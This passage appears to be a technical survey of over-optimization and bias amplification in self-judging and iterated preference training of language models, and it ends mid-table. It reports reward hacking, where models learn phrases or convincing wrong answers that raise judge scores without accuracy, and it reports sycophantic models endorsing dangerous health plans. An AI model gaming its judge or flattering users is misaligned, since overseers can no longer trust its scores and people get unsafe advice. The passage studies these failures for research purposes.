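Researchers had seen this rise and fall in reinforcement learning before anyone built self-judging loops. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a small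 reward model and scored the results with the gold one.

The gold score rose and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α and β are constants fitted to each reward model, and this β is unrelated to the one in DPO. The gain peaks where the derivative is zero, at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and falls to zero at 2.7 times that distance. When the researchers instead kept the best of *n* samples without training, the gain followed $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, which falls to zero at twice the peak distance.

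Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their peak came later and was higher. More training labels also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence worked no better than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Random errors in the score do not produce such a peak by themselves. If the score is quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, expected quality still rises with the score, at a slope of

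$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

This slope is less than one but always positive, so noise weakens the selection without reversing it. Quality declines only if the errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring answers, as in the example. Gao and colleagues think this happens when optimization produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, they say, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

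*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. DPO can evidently over-optimize the preferences in its training pairs even though it has no separate reward model to exploit.

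### Length as the measured case

Of the traits that selectors overrate, length is the best measured. Answers more than doubled in length in Yuan and colleagues' self-judging run, and the same can happen when a separate reward model ranks the answers. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, for three rounds on answers ranked by the reward model Starling-RM-34B. The first round used answers from an existing dataset, and the next two used the model's own.

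Without length control, the average answer reached about 5,600 characters by round three, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's. The raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 57.6 percent and the length-controlled rate was 45.5 percent. Length therefore inflated the raw win rate, but the model still improved on the starting model's length-controlled rate of 17.7 percent. One sentence in the paper gives the length-controlled rate as 12 percent, but it probably meant to report the 12.1-point gap between the two rates.

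To control length, Liu and colleagues added a term to the DPO loss from the second round on:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta m+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

The quantity *m* is the bracket in the ordinary loss, and |*y*| is an answer's length in tokens (words or word fragments). The paper sets α to 0.02. At the start of a round *m* is zero, so the ordinary loss gives every pair a gradient weight of 0.5. With the penalty, the weight falls to 0.12 if the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and rises to 0.88 if it is 100 tokens shorter. The model still learns from both kinds of pair, but much more from preferences that length cannot explain.

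| Model | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Length (characters) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17.7 | 12.4 | 1,376 | 72.0 |
| Round 1 | 29.4 | 30.5 | 2,058 | 73.7 |
| Round 2, with penalty | 42.1 | 41.7 | 1,938 | 66.4 |
| Round 3, with penalty | 50.5 | 50.3 | 2,045 | 65.8 |
| Round 3, no penalty | 45.5 | 57.6 | about 5,600 | – |

The penalty kept length steady and raised the length-controlled rate by five points, but it did not prevent other losses. GSM8K accuracy fell by more than seven points in round two, well beyond the test's error. On Arena-Hard, DPO on the first round's data alone scored 22.1 percent, compared with 20.7 percent after three rounds with the penalty and 18.1 percent after three without it.

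Length penalties have also had mixed results in single rounds of DPO. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), ordinary DPO reached its best win rate early, and further training mainly made answers longer. With a length penalty, the model kept improving over two passes through the data and finished with a higher win rate at almost half the length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a length penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not prevent the eventual decline in win rate, and may have made it worse. Both results make sense if length is only one of several traits that training can exploit.

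### Why a model's own answers invite length

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, tested whether the source of the answers matters. They trained Mistral-7B with DPO on about 60,000 prompts and used the same small reward model, PairRM, to rank either answers from other models or Mistral's own. Mistral's output averaged 1,623 characters after training on the other models' answers and 2,198 after training on its own. The length-controlled win rate was also higher with its own answers, at 23.7 percent compared with 20.8, so training on them made the output better as well as longer. Further rounds made the growth in length worse.

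Shen and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of a model's own answers. The chosen and rejected answers had a similarity of 0.86 (1 means identical) when both came from the model, and 0.64 when they came from elsewhere. Answers this similar are hard for a reward model to rank, but DPO still trains the model to widen the gap between their probabilities. Shen and colleagues suspect that this produces excessive gradients and long, less informative answers.

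A simple calculation shows why length in particular could increasingly determine which outputs are selected. Suppose the score is quality plus a small bonus for length, and the two are independent. If the standard deviation across candidates is 1 for quality and 0.3 for the bonus, length accounts for 8 percent of the variance in scores. If the candidates become so alike that the standard deviation of quality also falls to 0.3, length accounts for half. Its share grows because the candidates differ less in quality, even though the reward model's bonus for length is unchanged.

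Their remedy multiplies the reference model's part of the DPO loss by 1 + α. Pairs then count for more when the reference model gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Long answers usually have lower probabilities, so the change also tends to favour pairs with a shorter chosen answer. Like Pang and colleagues, they also add a term that directly raises the chosen answer's probability. With Llama-3-8B, the full method reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.2 percent with answers averaging 1,977 characters, though they picked the best round by its Arena-Hard score. With Mistral-7B, answers still averaged 2,423 characters.

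### Wrong answers that convince the judge

Even when length is controlled, a model can exploit a judge in other ways. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model that predicts how software environments will respond learned to insert claims such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. The researchers tied part of the reward to a rule-based check that such phrases could not influence.

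*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a more thorough experiment. Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K problems and judged its own answers correct or incorrect, without seeing the known solutions. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Zhou checked the final answers against the known solutions but did not use the results in training.

The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the model's accuracy at mathematics stayed at about 20 percent. In a longer version of the experiment, acceptance was near 90 percent after five rounds and accuracy was still flat. The model had not become worse at mathematics, but a developer who saw only the judge's verdicts would have thought it was nearly perfect.

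A judge that became more lenient could give the same figures, so Zhou also had the original, untrained judge mark the new answers. It accepted 65 percent of the wrong answers written before training and 89 percent of those written afterwards, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted had become shorter on average, so a length penalty would not have stopped them. When Zhou instead selected answers by checking them against known solutions, accuracy rose by three points and the judge's acceptance rate barely changed.

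The conditions were unusually favourable to this failure because Zhou kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a fixed format with its reasoning turned off. With reasoning allowed, accuracy was about 84 percent and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 8.6 points after training. The gap cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so a loop is most vulnerable to this failure on tasks that the model usually fails. Chance also affects the result. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, acceptance rose in three of five runs.

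The remedy was to make the judge write its own solution before comparing it with the answer. It then accepted 1.2 percent of the trained model's wrong answers, compared with 71.9 percent when the prompt only told it to recompute the result. A judge that solved each problem without seeing the answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers when used as the selector. This prevented the inflation, but accuracy still did not improve. The method also needs a judge that can solve the problem and a final answer that a program can match.

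### Whether several judges help

Combining selectors is a common defence against over-optimization. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used the set-up of Gao and colleagues but trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. When they picked the best of many samples, ranking each sample by the lowest of its five scores practically eliminated over-optimization. With reinforcement learning, they also needed a small KL penalty to achieve this.

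Zhou's results were much less encouraging. A panel of three judges from different model families, which had to be unanimous, accepted 44 percent of wrong answers before self-training and 65 percent afterwards. Training directly against such a panel raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 41 to 73 percent.

The difference is probably due to how much the models' errors overlap. Reward models that differ only in their random seeds make partly different mistakes, and taking the lowest score filters those out. Zhou's judges all responded to how plausible an answer looked, so when one overrated an answer, the others tended to as well.

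A common test for over-optimization compares scores from two judges. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, grades the model every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. A constant bias in either judge shifts its whole score curve, so only a widening gap between the curves counts as a warning. The test is sensible where no answer key exists, but it will miss errors that both judges share.

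### Training the judge as well

If a fixed selector becomes less reliable as the answers change, one option is to train it too. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* does this with a single model that answers prompts, judges the answers, and compares its own judgments as a "meta-judge".

The method builds preference pairs for answering in the same way as the self-judging baseline described earlier, in which the model scores each answer eleven times. To build pairs for judging, it takes the answer whose eleven scores vary most, since the judge is least certain about that answer. The meta-judge sees the prompt, the answer, the scoring rules and two of the judgments, and picks the more accurate judgment.

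The model compares each pair of judgments twice, with the order reversed the second time, because language models often favour one position. Wins in the favoured position count for less. If 60 percent of wins go to whichever judgment comes first, a win for the first judgment counts 0.4 and a win for the second counts 0.6. A Bradley–Terry model turns the results into a rating for each judgment. The highest-rated judgment becomes the chosen one and the lowest-rated the rejected one, unless the chosen judgment is too long. DPO then trains the model on both sets of pairs.

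Supervised training on examples of scoring raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.9 to 25.5 percent, and four rounds of self-training then raised it to 27.9, 32.7, 35.5 and 39.4 percent. The model led the self-judging baseline by 0.9, 2.3, 0.6 and 4.0 points in successive rounds. Its final lead on Arena-Hard was 1.8 points, which is within the test's margin of error.

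### How the judge drifted

The meta-judge developed strong biases after one round of training. The table shows how often the meta-judge picked the judgment with the higher score and how often it picked the first of two judgments.

| Meta-judge's choice | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 63.0 | 97.7 |
| First position, equal scores | 47.8 | 87.8 |
| First position, different scores | 41.1 | 56.2 |

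The first of these biases reinforces itself. When the meta-judge nearly always picks the judgment with the higher score, training on its choices teaches the judge to score more generously. The judge's average score for a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. Scores this close to the maximum separate good answers from better ones less clearly. The judge partly made up for this by giving scores such as 4.75, although its instructions called for whole points.

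Judging each pair in both orders does not remove the position bias. If the meta-judge always picks the first judgment, each judgment wins once, and the comparison doesn't show which is better.

The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds and used only answer pairs in rounds three and four. They say position bias held back round three, where the gain fell from 4.8 points to 2.8. The gain recovered to 4.0 points in round four, so the drift did not end the improvement, at least while judge training was off. Nobody has published results for these later rounds with judge training left on.

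How much the judge improved is also uncertain. Each model picked the best and worst answers from a fixed set, and GPT-4 then compared the two. In round two, GPT-4 agreed with the Meta-Rewarding judge 61.6 percent of the time and with the baseline's judge 54.9 percent. By round four the figures were 64.5 and 64.4 percent, even though the baseline did not include judge training. On 170 pairs labelled by GPT-4, the Meta-Rewarding judge scored 57.4 percent and the baseline's judge 53.0 percent, but each figure has a standard error of almost four points. Better judging may therefore explain the early lead but does not clearly explain the final one.

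Retraining a judge does not necessarily make it worse. *J-Zero* (2026) also retrains its judge every round, and the judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, rose steadily from 92.6 to 94.0 percent, with the largest improvement in open-ended chat. However, the judge was already very accurate at the start, and a fixed benchmark does not test it on the latest model's answers.

### Refitting the reward model on fresh labels

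Another way to keep the selector up to date is to collect new preferences on the latest model's answers and train the reward model again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If *k* rounds each cover a distance of *d*/*k*, and each starts with a reward model that is as good as new, the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

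Refitting therefore adds βd log *k*. The second round adds 0.69 βd, the third 0.41 βd and the fourth 0.29 βd, so each extra refit helps less. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment for four rounds, with eight random seeds for almost every variant. A 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled answers to 1,000 prompts each round in place of human raters. They trained a much smaller reward model on these labels, then used it to train a 410-million-parameter language model.

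Over-optimization decreased with every round. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the language model had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive at that distance, and the small reward model's score tracked it more closely. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained in every variant.

Keeping the labels from all rounds worked best, but that reward model also had four times as many labels by the end, and Gao and colleagues had already found that more labels help. The variant that used only the latest 1,000 labels is a fairer test of whether newer labels are better. It also did much better in round four than in round one, so newer labels helped more than the same number of old ones. Averaging or combining the reward models from different rounds did not clearly help, except with a larger reward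 model.

Wolf and colleagues found that the most robust choice was to restart the language model from its original version every round, even though this discards any useful training from earlier rounds. When training continued from the last model instead, the damage accumulated. The model over-optimized again in round two, and its average true score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Starting from a blend of earlier models gave steady improvement but could not recover the runs that had over-optimized most.

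All of this relies on labels from outside the loop, which a self-judging loop doesn't have. The 7-billion-parameter model's labels were correct by definition, so every round added correct labels for exactly the answers that the previous reward model had scored wrongly.

Even with accurate labels, refitting can fail if the reward model is too simple to learn from them. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the language model's answers determine what the next reward model learns, and that ordinary training ignores this influence. In their small simulations, the language model could settle on answers that the reward model overrated, and refitting on those answers reinforced the error. This happened mostly when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality, and a larger one often helped. Wolf and colleagues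 likewise got better results from a reward model with 160 million parameters than from one with 70 million.

Gauthier and colleagues correct for this by looking at how the last refit changed the reward model's scores. If the refit lowered the scores for a kind of answer, the model was probably overrating that kind before and may still be, so they lower its scores further. In a test with Llama-3.2-1B, the corrected loop won 242 comparisons with the ordinary one, lost 201 and tied 374. A version that used the true preferences during selection won by 440 to 256, but a real loop would not have access to those preferences.

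Fresh labels can also curb an unwanted trait, but improvement may slow. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) starts with preference data in which the chosen answers show a particular bias more often than the rejected ones. Early rounds raised the share of answers with the bias to nearly 100 percent. Both answers in most new pairs then had it, so the new labels no longer rewarded it, and reward models refitted on the combined data amplified it less. The gain in win rate also shrank.

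## Whether a model's own biases grow over the rounds

When a model judges its own answers, a habit in its writing may also be a preference in its judging. Each round would then strengthen the habit without any outside influence. The argument has four steps:

1. The starting model has some tendency, such as a political slant or a habit of flattering the user.
2. The model's selection favours answers that show this tendency.
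3. Training on the selected answers strengthens it.
4. The next round starts from the stronger form.

The formula for repeated selection makes this precise. Let $s_t$ be the share of answers that show the trait after *t* rounds, and *w* the weight that selection gives an answer. Ideal training then changes the odds of the trait as follows:

$$\frac{s_{t+1}}{1-s_{t+1}}=\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[w\mid\text{trait}]}{\mathbb{E}[w\mid\text{no trait}]}$$

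Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers show a trait, and selection in each round gives those answers, on average, 1.2 times the weight of the others. The share rises to 38 percent after five rounds and 61 percent after ten. If the weights are equal, the share stays at 20 percent on average, regardless of the number of rounds. The weights can differ because the judge scores the trait itself highly or because answers with the trait are better in other ways.

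Biases are easy to find in language models, but it is harder to tell whether selection favours them. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, studied how biases pass from one generation of a model to the next. Their conference poster reports that models asked to invent phrases for acronyms lean towards short, common words. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) traces several biases to the way models learn. For instance, predicting the next word favours frequent patterns, and writing one word at a time favours text that is coherent over short stretches.

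### Whether judges prefer their own answers

A judge shows self-preference when it favours its own answers over equally good answers from other models. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that, on news summaries, self-preference correlated with the ability to recognize one's own writing. Early measurements had a basic flaw, because a judge that writes better answers than other models should prefer them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" scores, which stand in for true quality, and counts only the difference as self-preference.

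Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that judges make many mistakes on questions they can't answer themselves, whoever wrote the answers. If a judge votes for its own wrong answer 40 percent of the time, but would vote for another model's wrong answer to the same question 35 percent of the time, only five points are self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this comparison, using 16 models and nine datasets, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

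The table shows their figures for one model family, Qwen2.5, on AlpacaEval prompts where the judge's own answer was the worse of the two.

| Judge's size (parameters) | Votes for its own worse answer (%) | Excess over votes for another model's poor answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8 | –0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7 | –0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4 | –2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9 | 9.2 |
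| 32 billion | 22.3 | 11.9 |

The small judges often chose their own answers when those were worse, but only because they were poor judges. The larger judges made this mistake less often, though self-preference accounted for about half of the largest model's remaining mistakes. These results cover one model family on one benchmark, but they are a concern for self-judging loops, which need capable judges.

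*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for a different cause of self-preference. Models judged selections instead of written text, which removed differences in writing style. When the judges did not know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

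*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether judges favour their own answers only because the text is familiar. It groups answers by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the judge, and compares the judge's own answers with others in the same group, using a ratio that exceeds 1 when judges favour their own work. Among the most familiar answers, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but only 1.03 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Familiarity therefore does not fully explain the bias, at least for code. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio reached 1.88 for answers that the judge recognized as its own.

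These studies apply less directly to self-judging loops than they may seem to. When a model compares four of its own answers, a bonus for its own authorship raises every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. The loop amplifies a habit only if the model prefers the answers that show it most. A preference for familiar text would have that effect, since a model's most typical answers are also the most familiar to it, but a response to authorship labels would not. Ordinary self-preference matters more when a loop includes answers from more than one model, as in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, where the current model scores its own answers alongside those of the original model.

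*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the self-training loop, because each model scores and revises only its own work. GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Gemini revised their work up to ten times on tasks that included translation and mathematics. The models' estimates of how much their text had improved grew faster than outside measures of its quality. Nobody trained the models between revisions, so repeated revision under a model's own judgment can be enough to produce text that the model overrates. The experiment cannot show whether training would build that tendency into the weights.

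### What iterated learning predicts

Cognitive scientists have long studied iterated learning, in which each person in a chain learns from the previous person's output. They first used it to explain how languages evolve, and Ren and colleagues apply it to language models.

In their version, each learner starts with the same prior, a set of initial probabilities for different habits. It observes examples from its predecessor and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule. An "interaction" phase then rules out habits that fail at some task, as selection does in a self-training loop. The learner adopts the most probable remaining habit and produces examples for its successor. Ren and colleagues argue that the chain converges on a habit at a peak of the prior, among those that the interaction phase allows, so a habit that was only slightly favored at first can displace all the others.

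Whether a bias grows can depend on how each learner chooses a style after updating its probabilities. Suppose the prior gives a 60 percent chance to a brief style and 40 percent to a wordy one. A brief writer produces a short answer 55 percent of the time and a wordy writer 45 percent, and each learner sees one answer from its predecessor. The brief style then has a probability of 65 percent after a short answer and 55 percent after a long one. If each learner adopts the most probable style, every learner becomes brief. If learners instead pick a style at random according to these probabilities, 60 percent of them will be brief in every generation. The chain then settles at the prior and does not exaggerate it, a classical result that *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) relies on to measure models' priors.

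The strength of the data also matters. If a brief writer gave short answers 70 percent of the time and a wordy writer gave them 30 percent of the time, a single long answer would make the next learner wordy. Even learners that adopt the most probable style would then be brief only half the time in the long run, which is below the prior probability. A prior dominates only when each generation learns too little from its predecessor to outweigh it. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* makes a similar point about its experiments, in which passing on 50,000 passages at a time slowed the growth of bias but did not eliminate it.

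Ren and colleagues acknowledge that self-judging does not fit this framework exactly, because the model passes on verdicts as well as examples. They suggest treating the verdicts as part of the data. On their poster, they add that updating a model's weights with methods such as DPO amplifies its prior bias more. However, every learner in the theory begins from the same prior, which resembles a loop that restarts from the original model each round. If each round continues from the previous round's model instead, the starting point changes.

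### When calibration limits the growth

Taori and Hashimoto (*Data Feedback Loops*, 2022) worked out a condition under which bias stays limited. They considered models that learn from the internet while their own outputs accumulate there. In each round, people add *m* new examples, the latest model adds *k*, and developers train a new model on everything collected so far.

Their condition is that training be "consistently calibrated", meaning that the average bias of a model's outputs differs from that of its training data by at most a small amount δ. The bias of the outputs then never differs from the human level by more than

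$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

To derive the formula, suppose the model's outputs differ from the human level by *A*. A fraction *k*/(*m* + *k*) of the new data comes from the model, so in the long run the data differ from the human level by that fraction of *A*. The next model can add at most δ to this difference. Setting *A* equal to the sum and solving for *A* gives the limit, which is 2δ if half the new data come from the model and 5δ if four-fifths do.

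Sampling matters because it preserves proportions. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of healthcare workers in which two-thirds are nurses, one-third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures tells them apart. A model that always gives the most likely label will call all of them nurses, so the next dataset will have a higher proportion of nurses. If the model samples its labels instead, it will call only two-thirds of them nurses.

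Their experiments mostly agree with this. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to complete sentences over 13 rounds, with the model writing four-fifths of the new examples. With sampled text, the average number of quotation marks, which they used as a sign of repetition, rose from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search, which looks for the most probable text, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, faster than the formula allowed. They had estimated δ from the first model alone, which can make the estimate too small. In an image-labelling task, women made up about 70 percent of the people in certain activities. The first model already labelled 90 percent as women, and this rose to 97 percent after 16 rounds.

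A self-judging loop breaks both conditions. It usually adds no human examples after the first round, so *m* is zero and the formula gives no limit. If the loop keeps all its old data and each batch is the same size, the more detailed version of the bound allows a bias of about 3δ after ten rounds. If it discards the old data, errors of δ can add up every round, reaching 11δ. The loop also trains on selected answers rather than a fair sample, so δ may not be small for traits that selection favours. The zero-gradient argument fails here too, because it assumes training on unselected answers. The theorem therefore can't rule out growing bias in such a loop, though this doesn't prove that bias will grow.

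### Planted traits in repeated fine-tuning

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* reports the broadest experiment on whether training strengthens a trait. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) The researchers gave a model one of seven traits by training it on a few examples, then trained a series of models, each on outputs from the one before. The traits were mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and "misalignment", which here meant giving risky financial advice.

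GPT-4o-mini scored the trait from 1 to 100 in each model's answers to 12 prompts. The researchers counted a run as showing amplification if any model from the fourth cycle on scored at least 15 points higher than the model with the newly planted trait. They chose this threshold to exceed the noise in the scores.

With ordinary supervised training, in which each cycle restarted from the original model, traits usually persisted or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of chat answers, traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth depended on small details of the setup. Superstitious optimism grew in a small Qwen3 model when the researchers used 24 examples to instill it and sampled 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but with 26 examples it had almost vanished by the sixth cycle. Larger samples made traits more stable but not stronger.

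The researchers then repeated the chat runs that had shown amplification. When they used the same model with the planted trait and new random seeds, amplification recurred in 43 of 170 attempts. When they also planted the trait again, amplification recurred in only one of 170. Most of the original cases therefore arose by chance from a particular starting model.

This is good evidence that copying does not automatically magnify a trait, but it is weaker evidence about biases a model already has. The planted traits were foreign to the original model, and every restart restored its original tendencies. Iterated learning would also predict that a foreign trait fades under these conditions, because the chain returns to the prior. A test of Ren and colleagues' theory would have to track a tendency the original model already had.

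### When DPO continues from the last model

DPO gave different results. In each cycle, the researchers sampled chosen answers from the latest model and rejected ones from the original model, then continued training the latest model on these pairs. In Qwen3-4B, superstitious optimism and bliss grew strongly under a wide range of settings, sometimes reaching an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew.

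When each cycle restarted from the original model, amplification appeared only with a constant learning rate and a large set of pairs, and even then the scores stopped rising after the second cycle. Supervised training on documents produced no significant amplification even when each cycle continued from the previous model. Bias grew reliably only when each cycle continued from the previous model and used pairs that compared the newer model's outputs with the older model's.

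The paper recommends restarts as a defence. A calculation suggests that they work less generally than the experiment implies. If chosen answers come from model *p* and rejected ones from model *q*, the model that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Let $\ell_j$ be the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability after *j* cycles to its probability under the original model. Ignoring a constant shared by all answers to a prompt, continuing from the last model gives $\ell_j=(1+1/\beta)\,\ell_{j-1}$, and restarting from the original model gives $\ell_j=(1/\beta)\,\ell_{j-1}$. With β at 0.1, each cycle would multiply this log ratio by 11 without restarts and by 10 with them. An ideal loop would therefore amplify the trait almost as fast with restarts as without them.

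The real runs differed because they were far from ideal. Most rounds made one pass over 40 to 160 pairs in batches of two, so a restarted model took at most 80 small steps from its starting point, while a continued model added its steps to those from all earlier rounds. This would also explain why amplification appeared under restarts only with heavier training. Restarting may protect much less against amplification in a loop that trains on many thousands of pairs each round.

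As a trait grew stronger, the answers usually became less coherent. Under supervised training, the superstitious model eventually answered almost entirely in lucky emojis. Under DPO, coherence ratings from GPT-4o-mini stayed fairly high in most runs, but the average sentence was much shorter by the fourth cycle. The number of plausible next words at each step at first rose along with the trait, so the answers did not simply converge on one text.

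The paper describes this degradation as a natural deterrent, because a developer would notice a broken model. Its results on sycophancy weaken that claim. The amplified models' praise became repetitive, but they stayed fluent while endorsing plans to stop taking medication or to replace surgery with essential oils. Users might well have rated such answers highly.

In the DPO experiment, the researchers labelled every newer answer as preferred, and those answers came from a model that already had the trait. The experiment shows how training responds to steady pressure in one direction, but it does not test whether a judge would choose the trait. In a self-judging loop, that pressure would have to come from the model's own choices among answers it had generated itself.

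### When the trait goes with better answers

Selection can favour a trait that is not one of the selection criteria if answers with that trait tend to be better. *Alignment Tampering* deliberately created this situation by training Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", its answers that mentioned AI were usually better than those that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

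In 41.2 percent of the resulting pairs, only the chosen answer mentioned AI, while in 0.1 percent only the rejected one did. With human raters, the figures were 36.1 and 1.3 percent. When two answers had nearly the same content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79 percent of the time. Even so, DPO and reinforcement learning both raised the share of answers with the keyword from 19 percent to 100 percent.

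The size of the effect depended on how strongly the keyword correlated with quality. Picking the best of 16 answers raised the share that mentioned AI from 11 to 33 percent when those answers were only slightly better than the rest, but did not raise it when they were no better. Four outside reward models that did not favour the keyword in matched answers also amplified it, so replacing the judge would not have helped. Other planted biases, including sexism, brand promotion and self-preservation, were also amplified.

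In the paper's five-round loop, the keyword spread quickly at first, but by the fifth round it was spreading much more slowly and quality was improving much less. Each round restarted training from the initial model.

The earlier rounds show that a bias can grow despite restarts if each round trains for long enough and the data still reward it. The later decline also depended on the restarts, because a pair neither rewards nor penalizes a trait that both answers show. If the loop had continued from the last model instead, the trait's rate could therefore have stayed close to 100 percent.

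GPT-4.1 did the ranking throughout, so the model being trained did not judge its own outputs. The paper does not establish whether such a strong link between bias and quality arises in ordinary training. It cites some suggestive evidence, including a finding by Fulay and colleagues (2024) that reward models trained to prefer true statements can acquire a political slant.

### Continuing and retraining on political news

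Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, compared continued training with restarts, using a bias they had not exaggerated as strongly. "Performative" means that a model's behaviour affects the data it receives later. For instance, if a model serves one group of users badly, those users may leave, and the next model will receive fewer of their requests.

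In the main experiment, models wrote continuations of American news articles and trained on their own text for three rounds. To imitate users leaving, the researchers cut left-leaning articles from 40 to 22 percent of the prompts. They then tested each model on 1,000 articles, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, and used a classifier to measure the percentage of right-leaning continuations, which would be about 50 for an unbiased model. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B.

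| Training text | Each round starts from | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | Last model | 55.9 | 63.3 | 68.1 | 71.4 |
| Model's own | Original model | 55.9 | 62.2 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| Human | Last model | 55.9 | 57.3 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Human | Original model | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 60.9 |

The human rows show how much of the rise came from the changing mix of articles. Compared with them, training on the model's own text added about 12 points when each round continued from the previous round's model and 4 points when each round restarted. The difference is well beyond the standard error of about 1.5 points. Restarting slowed the growth but did not prevent it, and the growth occurred without anyone selecting among the answers.

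The departure of users may not have been the main cause. In runs with Llama 2 7B, the right-leaning share rose from 58 to 74.0 percent with the changing mix, and to 74.6 percent when the mix stayed fixed but the prompts were new each round. With the same prompts every round, it reached 70.6 percent. An earlier study, *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), also found a growing right-leaning bias in GPT-2, even when the researchers prevented model collapse.

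Bias does not always grow in these loops. Wang, Cai and colleagues found that the gap in accuracy between easy and hard mathematics problems shrank. But overall accuracy also fell, so the smaller gap was not an improvement.

Their short experiment with DPO is the most relevant to preference training. They formed pairs using only a fluency score, without regard to politics. When each round continued from the last model, the right-leaning share started at 63.1 percent and was then 63.1, 63.1 and 61.3 percent. With restarts, it ended at 62.5 percent. These results match what the odds formula predicts when selection doesn't depend on a trait, though a single set of runs can't rule out a small effect.

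Selection can also counteract a bias. In supervised training, the researchers generated several continuations per prompt and favoured those that were fluent and close in content to the real article. They also drew more text from left-leaning prompts. This slowed the growth of bias more than any alternative they tried on the news task. Keeping all earlier data also helped, but did not return the bias to its starting level.

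### What a direct test would need

None of these training experiments used the model being trained as its own judge.

| Work | What decides which outputs are preferred | Is it self-judging? | Does training continue from the last model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pride and Prejudice* | The model's own assessment | Yes | No training |
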